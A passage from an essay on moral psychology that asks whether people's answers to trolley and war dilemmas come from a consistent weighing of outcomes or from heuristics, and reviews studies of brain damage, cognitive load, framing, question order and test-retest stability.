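However, Cosmides and colleagues go too far in also claiming that no version of the dual-process theory can explain the results. If emotion supplies a value for the civilians spared, reasoning supplies a value for the soldiers saved, and the person picks the option with the highest total, then she is maximizing a function and will satisfy GARP whenever that function has a suitable shape. The fitted formula is itself a sum of one term for civilians and one for soldiers. Greene's integrated model may be too vague about how the two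 processes combine to predict this result, as his critics say, but it still allows them to combine consistently.

### Simple rules that also pass

According to Ricardo Guzmán, when intuitive moral judgments respect GARP, the best explanation is that a cognitive system constructed a rightness function and maximized it. He said this in Estrada's *The World According to GARP* (2022), a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

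His team reaches this conclusion by elimination. Three inflexible rules pass the test: always spare the civilians, always save the soldiers, or switch from the first to the second at a fixed rate of exchange. None of these rules ever produces a compromise, and the team concludes that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP. They argue that conscious reasoning could not do so either, because people would have to check each new answer against a record of up to 435 earlier comparisons.

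Suppose, as a simple counterexample, that a man always spares half of the civilians and saves half of the soldiers. He ignores the rate of exchange and doesn't need to remember his earlier answers. Yet if the menu lets him choose exact halves, he makes the same choices as someone who multiplies the civilians spared (c) by the soldiers saved (s) and picks the bundle with the largest product. If C is the largest number of civilians he could spare and S the largest number of soldiers he could save, the available bundles satisfy s = S − (S/C)c, so the product is largest at c = C/2 and s = S/2. This product is a Cobb–Douglas function, and anyone who maximizes such a function satisfies GARP.

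Choices made by the rule also remain consistent under the rounding used in the experiment. Suppose he takes the middle option on every menu and, when two options share the middle, takes the one that saves more soldiers. He then compromises on 15 of the 21 menus that participants saw and never violates GARP.

Few participants can have followed this rule strictly. It always selects an intermediate option when there is one, but people who compromised chose one only 58% of the time when they could. The rule also cannot explain how the averages changed. Participants had intermediate options at exchange rates from 1.17 to 3.5 soldiers per civilian. Over that range, the share of soldiers saved rises from 43% to 69% under the fitted baseline function, but stays at 50% for someone who splits everything in half. People who always gave the same extreme answer contributed nothing to this rise, and the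 6% who switched between extremes could add at most 6 of the 26 percentage points, so the rest must have come from people who compromised.

A slightly more complex rule also accounts for this. Suppose a woman spares all the civilians if each civilian death would save fewer than 1.3 soldiers, saves all the soldiers if it would save three or more, and otherwise follows the middle-option rule. Her 21 answers would include ten compromises, close to the average among people who compromised, and no GARP violations. If different people had different cutoffs, the average share of soldiers saved would rise gradually, as it did in the experiment. She could also apply the rule consciously, because she only has to remember two cutoffs instead of 435 comparisons.

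Some function fits the answers of anyone who passes the test, so a defender of the trade-off system could say that she is still maximizing one. But this fit cannot support the further claim that her mind constructs and maximizes a function. The experiment makes it very unlikely that most people answered at random, or that emotion and reason prevailed unpredictably from one case to the next, but it does not exclude rules like hers.

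Finer menus could help detect such rules. If participants could choose in steps of ten thousand lives, a person who weighs the two groups with a smooth function should shift her choice a little whenever the rate of exchange changes, while the woman with the cutoffs would stay at half and then jump to an extreme. Guzmán and colleagues have posted their data online, so anyone can already check how many of the people who compromised fit a rule like hers.

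### One lasting function or several temporary ones

Between the two versions, 78% of participants changed at least some of their answers, generally in a sensible direction. If consent to a war makes someone a more acceptable victim, a participant should never spare more civilians when the civilians supported the war than when they opposed it, and should never save more soldiers when the soldiers volunteered than when they were conscripted. The judgments of 69% of participants met this condition in all 21 scenarios, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated agents that responded only to incentives. Excluding the 367 people who could not fail because they gave the same extreme answer throughout, the figure was still 62%.

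Most people who changed their answers between versions were still consistent within each one. Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind built one rightness function for the first war, discarded it, and built another for the second. But a single permanent function would explain the answers equally well if it treated conscripts and volunteers as different goods, and did the same for civilians who supported the war and those who opposed it. As with death by pushing, the number of functions we need depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

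Whichever description is right, the experiment found only local consistency. Within each version, participants judged one kind of conflict in a single short session, and only the numbers changed. Nobody had to compare a push with a trap door, or a bombing campaign with a runaway trolley, so a person could pass this test and still make circular judgments about the trolley cases. The theory does not predict consistency across situations either, because the trade-off system calculates new weights for each one. It is therefore a weaker claim than a strong utility-function reading, which requires a single ranking behind a person's answers to every dilemma.

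## How heuristics could produce the same judgments

The rule with two cutoffs can pass a consistency test, but it is an invented example. Psychologists have proposed better-supported mechanisms to explain why most people would pull the switch but far fewer would push. They disagree about what stops people from pushing and how much of that is inherited rather than learned.

### Emotion and reasoning

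According to Greene's dual-process theory, imagining the shove in the footbridge case produces a feeling that it would be wrong, while counting the deaths favors pushing, and most people go with the feeling. Pulling a lever doesn't resemble an attack, so the switch case provokes little feeling and people decide by counting deaths. In *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, Bammel (2024) explains that Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings for ordinary scenes and a manual mode for unusual ones.

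The first evidence came from a 2001 study in which Greene's team scanned the brains of people judging "personal" dilemmas modeled on the footbridge case and "impersonal" ones modeled on the switch case. Areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and areas associated with working memory during the impersonal ones. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that comparing dilemmas doesn't show what the theory needs, which is that people who approve of pushing use different areas from people who refuse. A 2004 study by Greene's team supplied some of the missing evidence. According to *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, areas associated with abstract reasoning and control were more active when people gave utilitarian answers than when they didn't. Even so, scans can't show whether the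 activity causes the judgment or results from it.

Studies of brain damage offer better evidence about causes. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region needed for normal social emotions such as guilt and compassion. The patients' general intelligence was largely intact, but emotionally charged pictures did not produce the normal change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

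On eleven impersonal dilemmas, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. On thirteen difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants. At that odds ratio, if 20% of healthy people approved of an act, 54% of patients would. Yet every patient rejected the harm in eight easier personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it, so they had not lost the rule against harming people. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit norms, including one that favors saving more lives.

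Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember events and imagine scenes, seems to have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing someone less often than comparison participants did and showed more arousal in their skin conductance. (Psychologists call a refusal to sacrifice someone "deontological", after moral theories based on duties.) Greene considers studies of such patients some of the most dramatic evidence for his theory, although he acknowledges a conflicting study of people with amnesia.

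It is less clear what damage to the prefrontal cortex takes away. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on emotional responsiveness won't work. Koenigs and colleagues had argued that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked.

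The patients' neglect of intentions is harder to explain away. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by their outcomes. Someone who ignores intentions might approve of the push, whatever she feels about it, because she sees no difference between killing a man as a means and killing him as a side effect.

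Greene's theory originally held that the feeling comes first and that counting takes time and effort. If so, distracting people should interfere with the counting but not with the feeling. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. Their 82 participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever a 5 appeared. Utilitarian answers took 0.75 seconds longer with the distraction, and other answers did not slow down. But participants gave utilitarian answers just as often with the distraction as without it.

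Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed their answers to four dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases. Several smaller experiments found fewer utilitarian answers under cognitive load, and *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the question as still debated. People may also take longer to give an answer just because it is an unusual one. Tinghög and colleagues cite research in which utilitarian answers were no slower than others when a dilemma divided people evenly.

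Counting five lives against one may take little effort. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people who refused to sacrifice someone were less confident when refusing would cost more lives, even while a demanding task occupied them. In 2023, Greene gave up the claim that the feeling comes first. He now thinks that both responses come to mind quickly and that people need further processing to choose between them, but he still holds that distinct processes produce them. Bammel objects that the theory treats these processes as separate modules in the brain. He argues that if the brain works as one interconnected system, we can expect at most that some networks contribute more to one kind of judgment than to another.

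### A learned aversion to kinds of action

Fiery Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) and Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality* (2013) replace the contrast between emotion and reason with one from research on learning. In model-based evaluation, a person uses a model of what causes what to forecast an action's outcomes, then judges how good or bad they are. She can also rely on a value that past experience has attached to the action itself, which is called model-free evaluation.

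Suppose a girl starts with no feelings about shoving people, and every shove ends in tears and a scolding, which we can score as −10. Each time, the value she attaches to shoving moves a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value).

After 20 shoves, the stored value is about −8.8. If the next shove is part of a game and she knows it hurt nobody, the value still rises only to about −7.9. A forecast would reflect that knowledge immediately.

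Few people have any such history with railway switches, so little counteracts the forecast in the switch case, whereas the stored aversion to shoving counteracts it in the footbridge case. This also explains why people approve of dropping a man through a trap door more often than of pushing him by hand. Greene has adopted the distinction and thinks it explains the answers of the patients with hippocampal damage. If they have trouble imagining outcomes, the stored aversion should influence their answers more.

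Cushman, Kurt Gray and colleagues tested the aversion directly in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Volunteers carried out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, knowing that nobody would get hurt. Their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who watched pretend attacks, or of people who made equally strenuous movements that did not look harmful. Expecting an injury can't easily explain this, because the volunteers knew there would be none. Neither can sympathy for an imagined victim, since the people watching should also have felt it.

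Bodily reactions seem to be related to moral judgments, even though people can react to acts that hardly anyone thinks wrong, such as firing a fake gun on stage. The same researchers found that people whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to endorse harm in a dilemma. In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (2014), Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how much they would mind performing harmless acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. The answers predicted condemnation of harm in dilemmas better than distress at other people's suffering did.

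### Shortcuts that usually work

Some heuristics work without strong feelings. Jonathan Baron argued in *Nonconsequentialist Decisions* (1994) that people adopt rules because following them usually has good results, then also apply them in cases where it doesn't. "Do no harm" is generally good advice, but people who follow it too rigidly may refuse to vaccinate a child because the vaccine has a small risk of killing the child, even when the disease is more likely to do so.

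This rule predicts refusal in both trolley cases, since pulling the switch also kills someone. Baron's account needs a narrower rule to explain why people judge the two cases differently. *The Preference for Indirect Harm* (2002), which he wrote with Edward Royzman, offers one based on their finding that people prefer to cause harm indirectly. Pulling a switch is less direct than pushing a man to his death.

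In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to law and public policy. In one of his examples, people choose between two cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first has a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second has a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. Most people choose the first car, although it is almost twice as dangerous. Sunstein attributes this to a rule against betrayals of trust, which people apply to safety devices as well as to each other. He expects such rules to go wrong most often in unusual cases like the trolley problem.

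In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating shortcuts as inferior substitutes for calculation. In an uncertain world, a simple rule can do better than calculation because it depends on fewer estimates, each of which could be wrong. Suppose people on bridges are confident that a heavy man's body will stop a trolley, but this is true only one time in twenty. Twenty pushes would then kill twenty people and save five on average, so a rule against pushing would do better than their calculations. The footbridge case removes this advantage by stipulating that the push will work.

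Gigerenzer also argues that behavior depends on how a rule interacts with its environment. People who stick with the default become organ donors in countries with an opt-out system but not in those with an opt-in system, without any difference in how much they value donation. This rule doesn't predict most people's answer in the switch case, where the default is to let the trolley run and most would intervene. His general point still matters for trolley cases, because the same answer can come from a sensible rule in one environment and a foolish one in another.

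### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, another legal scholar, thinks that people follow unconscious moral principles much as speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), he proposes that someone who hears a dilemma first works out who does what, what it causes and what the agent intends, then applies principles to this analysis. One is the principle of double effect, which Foot examined. It permits a harmful act only if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is not a means to the good result, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option is available.

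The principle permits pulling the switch because the death is a side effect and five lives outweigh it, but it forbids pushing the man off the footbridge because that means attacking him as a means of saving the others. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that defenders of moral grammar doubt whether judgments depend on emotion at all, since judging an act requires working out facts about agents and intentions. For example, a person would hardly be horrified by a killing she took for an accident.

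The best evidence for this account comes from two cases in which the agent makes the same movements. In Thomson's loop case, only the man's body can stop the trolley. In the other case, a heavy object on the loop would stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Marc Hauser, Cushman and colleagues reported in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007) that 56% approved when the man's body was the means of stopping the trolley and 72% when his death was a side effect. Most people could not adequately justify treating such cases differently.

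A learned aversion to pushing cannot explain this difference, because nobody pushes anyone. Crockett suggested that people may tend to stop thinking through a plan when they reach a painful step, so they would be less likely to get as far as the rescue when it depends on a man's death. Double effect cannot explain why pushing by hand gets less approval than the trap door, since both use the victim's body as a means. People probably respond to both intentions and physical force, and each theory explains only one of these well.

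### What upbringing contributes

Mikhail suggests that some of this grammar is innate, partly because children draw subtle distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. Shaun Nichols and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). A child who sees adults scold people for dropping litter could infer either "don't drop litter" or the broader rule "don't let litter lie around". Someone who walks past another person's litter breaks only the broader rule.

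Suppose there are ten kinds of littering, and that the broader rule also prohibits ten kinds of failure to deal with litter. If the child sees five violations, picked at random, and all are cases of littering, the narrower rule predicts this with certainty. Under the broader rule, each violation has only a one-in-two chance of being a case of littering, so the probability of five in a row is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

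The evidence therefore favors the narrower rule by 32 to 1. Nichols and colleagues found that adults who learned made-up rules from examples drew this kind of inference. They also searched transcripts of adults talking to young children, where corrections were overwhelmingly about what a child had done rather than what the child had allowed to happen.

The argument depends on the examples being a fair sample of violations. If parents scold a child for dropping litter mainly because that is easier to notice, the child will infer a narrower rule than the parents had in mind. The argument also doesn't explain by itself why people judge the trolley cases differently, because pulling the switch and pushing are both acts that kill someone.

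An experiment with teacups comes closer. In *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules* (2006), Nichols and Ron Mallon described children whose mother had forbidden them to break any cups. One child diverts a toy train away from five cups and toward one. Another throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from breaking several others. Participants were more likely to say that the child who threw the cup had broken the rule. Few people get very upset about a broken cup, so people can distinguish between the two kinds of case without a strong emotional reaction.

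Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, also doubts that people need an innate moral faculty. He thinks children can acquire moral understanding with the same general abilities they use to learn about causes and other people's minds. Such learning can go beyond stored habits. When rats rest, for example, their brain activity traces routes through a maze that they have never taken, including shortcuts. If people learn about social situations in a similar way, some of their quick reactions to dilemmas could reflect a model of what usually happens when one person pushes another.

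### What evolution may have contributed

Greene has suggested that our ancestors evolved an alarm against close-range violence, the only kind they could commit. A switch that kills at a distance would not set it off. This conjecture fits the findings that personal force affects judgments in every cultural cluster and that blood vessels constrict during pretend attacks. But children everywhere can discover that pushing hurts people, so similar judgments across cultures could also result from similar experiences.

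Animals provide some evidence that an aversion to harming others is older than human culture. In 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues reported that most of the rhesus monkeys they tested would go hungry rather than operate a device that gave them food and shocked another monkey. This aversion differs somewhat from the alarm that Greene describes, because the monkeys avoided harming another animal from a distance, and his alarm is not supposed to respond to such harm.

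In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues write that in evolutionary models, selection often favors cooperative ways of dividing goods but does not guarantee them. This makes it plausible that evolution shaped some of our moral intuitions, but the models show only what selection could produce, not that it produced a particular rule about pushing. Nobody has directly tested whether ancestral violence explains people's judgments about the footbridge case.

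### Shortcuts to agreement

Baron and Greene treat moral rules as low-effort ways of approximating the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues think that many rules instead approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Negotiating every decision would take too long, so we imagine what others would accept, or reuse rules and precedents from earlier agreements. They call this theory resource-rational because it takes into account the time and effort needed to reach an agreement.

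The difference from maximizing welfare shows up when two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. If Ann gets x tokens, their total gain is 20 − x dollars, which is highest when she gets nothing. Ann would not agree to that. A standard model of bargaining, the Nash solution, instead maximizes the product of their gains,

x × 2(10 − x),

which is highest at x = 5. Each person gets five tokens, although this reduces the total gain from $20 to $15.

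In one experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor is out of reach. People's judgments fit a model in which this is acceptable if the neighbor's share is large enough that he would have agreed. Models based on a fixed rule or on total welfare fit less well.

The trolley cases are harder for this theory to explain. If the six people could negotiate before learning where each would stand, all of them should accept both the switch and the push, since either would reduce each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. If they already knew their positions, the potential victim would presumably refuse both. Neither negotiation explains why people tend to accept the switch but reject the push, so the theory has to attribute the difference to a stored rule against pushing. Yet Levine and colleagues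 expect people to rely less on stored rules when a situation is unusual and the stakes are high, as in the footbridge case. They could reply that nothing is really at stake in a hypothetical dilemma. They also say their theory does not cover every moral judgment.

### Which findings count against a weighted trade-off

Much of this evidence fits a utility function as well as it fits heuristics. A function can include one penalty for pushing and another for using someone as a means, whether people learned these penalties or inherited them. A person who adds her stored aversion to her forecast of deaths is using a function like the one that subtracts 1 for every death and 6 for pushing.

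The same account can explain the effects of brain damage. Suppose damage reduces the penalty for pushing from 6 to 3. The patient now ranks pushing one man (−4) above letting five die (−5). She can still reject abandoning a baby to avoid a burden, because that saves no lives. A smaller penalty therefore produces the pattern that Koenigs and colleagues found, without any change in how the patient combines the considerations.

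Some findings support weighing. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) discusses an experiment in which Shenhav and Greene asked people separately which option felt worse, which did more good and which was more acceptable overall. The first two assessments together predicted the overall judgment. In another of Nichols and Mallon's experiments, pushing one man could prevent a catastrophe that would kill billions. Many participants said the push broke a moral rule but was not wrong all things considered. Like the compromises in the war dilemma, these answers suggest that many people don't treat the prohibition as absolute.

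The pretend attacks are the best evidence for a heuristic, because people remained averse to them even when they knew the attacks would do no harm. This finding helps explain how the penalty arises, but it doesn't show whether a person's answers form a consistent ranking. The experiments on distraction test that more directly. Distracting people should often change their answers if those answers depend on which process happens to prevail, but not if they come from a stable ranking. The large experiment by Tinghög and colleagues favors stability, although it compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.

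Quinlan and Cohen identify another problem with inferring how people decide from the answers they give. If half of participants approve of pulling the switch, that half may be counting lives while the other half follows a duty not to kill. But everyone might also be using the same unreliable process, or answering at random. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to question the same people repeatedly and vary the options, wording and order.

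## Whether answers survive changes of wording, order, options and day

If a person's answers come from one fixed ranking of outcomes, her answer to a dilemma should not depend on its wording, the dilemma she read before it, or the day she answers. Adding an option should not change how she ranks the others. Psychologists have tested each of these predictions, mostly with cases like the switch and the footbridge.

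### Wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, worded the same dilemmas in terms of killing for half of their participants and in terms of saving for the other half. In the switch case, one group read that pulling the switch would result in the death of the person on the side track, while the other read that it would result in the rescue of the five. Both groups knew that pulling it would leave five people alive and one dead, but more people agreed to pull it when the wording mentioned the rescue.

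Most research on wording uses a different problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Of the participants told that the first program would save 200 people, 72% preferred it, compared with only 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome.

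*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. When separate groups read the two descriptions, their answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would raise approval from 50% to 69%. But small experiments with weak effects were suspiciously rare, and many results only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers estimated what the missing experiments would have found, the average effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations, which would raise approval from 50% to 59%.

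Roughly 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or variations on it, so the average is weak evidence about trolley cases. The problem's two descriptions may not be equivalent. David Mandel reported in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so someone who reads the descriptions this way can prefer the first without being inconsistent.

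People give somewhat more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, according to *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people. The effect was 0.32 standard deviations for personal dilemmas, the category modeled on the footbridge case, and there was no reliable effect for impersonal ones. This pattern would make sense if a foreign language weakens the feeling against pushing someone, though people may also understand the story less well.

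Some changes that seem to affect only the wording also alter the facts. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz found in 2008 that 90% of participants thought it permissible for "John" to pull the switch, compared with 65% when the person at the switch was "you". Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objects that a reader knows far more about her own motives and abilities than about John's. This change may therefore be morally relevant, like the victims' willingness to take part in the war dilemma.

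### Order

Whether people approve of pulling the switch depends on what they have just read. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), one of those Demaree-Cotton collected, 94% found pulling the switch acceptable when that case came first, but only 78% did after reading the footbridge case. Approval of pushing barely changed, at 46% after reading the switch case and 48% when the footbridge case came first.

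Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five trolley cases either from most to least agreeable or in reverse. In the first order, 32% said the agent shouldn't pull the switch, compared with 68% in the second. Opposition to pushing again hardly changed, from 76% to 80%. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the asymmetry matches the earlier result.

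The switch case may be more vulnerable to order effects because people can see it either as a rescue in which someone dies or as a killing that saves lives, and reading about a push draws attention to the killing. Order also affects answers to Thomson's loop case. In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues, 34% of participants who had first read the switch case denied that diverting the trolley onto the loop was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had first read the footbridge case. Experiments that use the loop to separate intention from physical force therefore need to vary the order of the cases.

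*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, 2012) found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of cases in which someone's death was a means of saving five people in one case and a side effect in the other. In one pair, 70% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the killing as a means came first, compared with 54% when the side effect came first.

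The order of the cases apparently also influenced whether some philosophers accepted a general moral principle. At the end, participants judged the principle that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it if they had seen the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% if they had seen them second. The gap was similar among those with doctorates in ethics (59% against 40%), but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

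Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which used trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. Some participants had to wait before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. The wait and the instructions didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

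Demaree-Cotton argues that such effects are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable. If approval is 94% in one order and 78% in the other, she infers that 16% of people would have answered differently if the order had been switched. Across the experiments she surveys, she estimates that about 80% of people would have given the same answer either way.

McDonald and colleagues reject this inference. They argue that the difference between two groups hides how much people vary in their susceptibility to framing and does not give the chance that a frame determined a randomly selected person's judgment. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the 16-point gap shows only that at least 16% of people would change their answer. The share could be as high as 28% if the 6% who reject the switch in the first order would all approve of it in the second and 22% would change the other way.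 For the pair of cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, where the figures were 70% and 54%, the same calculation gives a range of 16% to 76%.

To narrow this range, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of this design is that people who notice they are reading the same dilemma again may repeat their first answer to appear consistent.

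### Added options

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger argued that many people reject pushing only because the story offers so few alternatives. In one of his cases, a trolley will kill six people if you do nothing. You can divert it toward three others, make it collide with a second trolley carrying two people, or use a remote control to start a very heavy man's skates and send him into the first trolley's path. Unger reported that most people favor sacrificing the one man in this case, although they disapprove when doing nothing is the only alternative. He thought the intermediate options free people from a distorting habit of seeing the man as separate from the emergency.

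Christopher Shallow, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin found, in *Trolley Problems in Context* (2011), that judgments about an act depend on which other acts are available. A blog post, *To push or not to push* (2015), describes a test that offered two, three or five options. With two options, a majority judged it impermissible to push a very large man. With five, an even larger majority judged it permissible.

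A fixed ranking cannot produce the change Unger described. Suppose an act is permissible if and only if no available option ranks above it. If pushing is impermissible when the only alternative is doing nothing, then doing nothing must rank above pushing. When we add more options, doing nothing is still available and still ranks above pushing, so pushing is still impermissible. Adding options therefore can't make an impermissible act permissible, though it can do the reverse.

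The woman with the trap door could defend her third choice by saying that she had to put somebody on the track. Unger's participants can't use this defense because they can still do nothing.

The philosopher Frances Kamm, who criticized Unger's method, argues that an otherwise forbidden act can become permissible when it replaces a permissible act that would harm the same person more. If you may divert a trolley toward a man and kill him, perhaps you may instead push him aside and break his leg. But the man on skates would be safe under every other option, so this principle does not explain why adding those options should make it permissible to kill him.

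### The same question on another day

The simplest test is to ask the same question again. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, then repeated them in the same order six to eight days later with different names for the characters. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. On average across the dilemmas, 14% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient for his organs to 20% for one about gas, and was 10% for the footbridge case.

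These reversals were spread across many participants, rather than coming mainly from a few careless ones. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants reversed no verdict, 33% reversed one, and 16% reversed two. Better arguments explained few of the reversals. After a third session, 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

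Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions more often. Their participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. In the larger of two experiments, which had 52 participants after exclusions, one difficult pair looked like this:

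| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A received 63% of the choices. The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's choices that went to the patient she picked more often, which averaged 86% for this pair and at least 99% for pairs where nearly everyone agreed. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, but in the detailed results the range is 10–14% for the cases that divided participants.

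These percentages are not directly comparable with the reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas. If a participant departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. Some people are much more stable than others, so in a group that averages 14% departures, the average probability that two answers disagree could be anywhere from 14% to 24%.

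People changed their answers to the difficult pairs more often when the two patients had similar scores. The team estimated from each participant's choices how much weight she gave to years of life, dependents and the other features, and used those weights to score each patient. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

### Hypothetical answers and real conduct

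An answer that someone repeats every week may still not predict what she would do. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They showed participants two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, and told them the five would get a painful but nonlethal electric shock in 20 seconds. Pressing a button would redirect the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that.

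Of the 192 people who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. Participants' earlier answers to a set of traditional dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision.

In a reply the following year, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that the researchers had overlooked evidence linking dilemma answers to behavior. They also thought that the main purpose of trolley cases is to expose the processes behind moral judgment, as visual illusions expose the workings of vision. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest relationship, because only about 31 people let the five mice face the shock. And it compared a single act involving mice with answers to dilemmas about killing people, which someone may reasonably treat differently.

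Other experiments have found similar gaps. In *Do as I Say, Don't Do as I Do* (2015), Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman created trolley problems with real economic consequences. People's moral judgments depended on how the harm came about, but their decisions did not. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues reported in 2014 that many people who gave non-utilitarian answers to written dilemmas acted in a utilitarian way in virtual reality versions of the same dilemmas, even though they were more emotionally aroused there. If stronger emotion always favored refusal, we would expect more refusals in virtual reality.

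These findings show limits on what a function fitted to questionnaire answers can predict, but they don't show that either the answers or the acts are inconsistent. Someone may use one stable ranking to judge what is right and another to decide what to do, especially when acting requires a personal sacrifice.

### Noise, bias and preferences made on the spot

A person's answer may change for at least three reasons, which predict different patterns of answers. She may have a fixed utility function and sometimes make random errors. A particular wording or order may push her answers in a predictable direction. Or she may have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever comes to mind.

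| Explanation | Same question on different days | New wording or order | Answers within one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise around a fixed function | Changes in both directions, mostly in close calls | No average shift | As likely to conflict as answers from different days |
| Systematic framing effect | No change if the wording and order stay the same | Shifts in a predictable direction | Consistent while the framing stays the same |
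| Preference constructed while answering | Changes when different considerations come to mind | Earlier answers influence later ones | More consistent with one another than with answers from other days |

A common model of noise says that if option A has x more utility than option B, a person chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When x is 4, she chooses A 98% of the time, and her answers on two days disagree only about 4% of the time. When x is 0.5, she chooses A 62% of the time, and her answers disagree about 47% of the time. The kidney experiment also found stable answers to easy cases and unstable answers to close ones. Asking her repeatedly and taking the majority answer would reveal which option she ranks higher.

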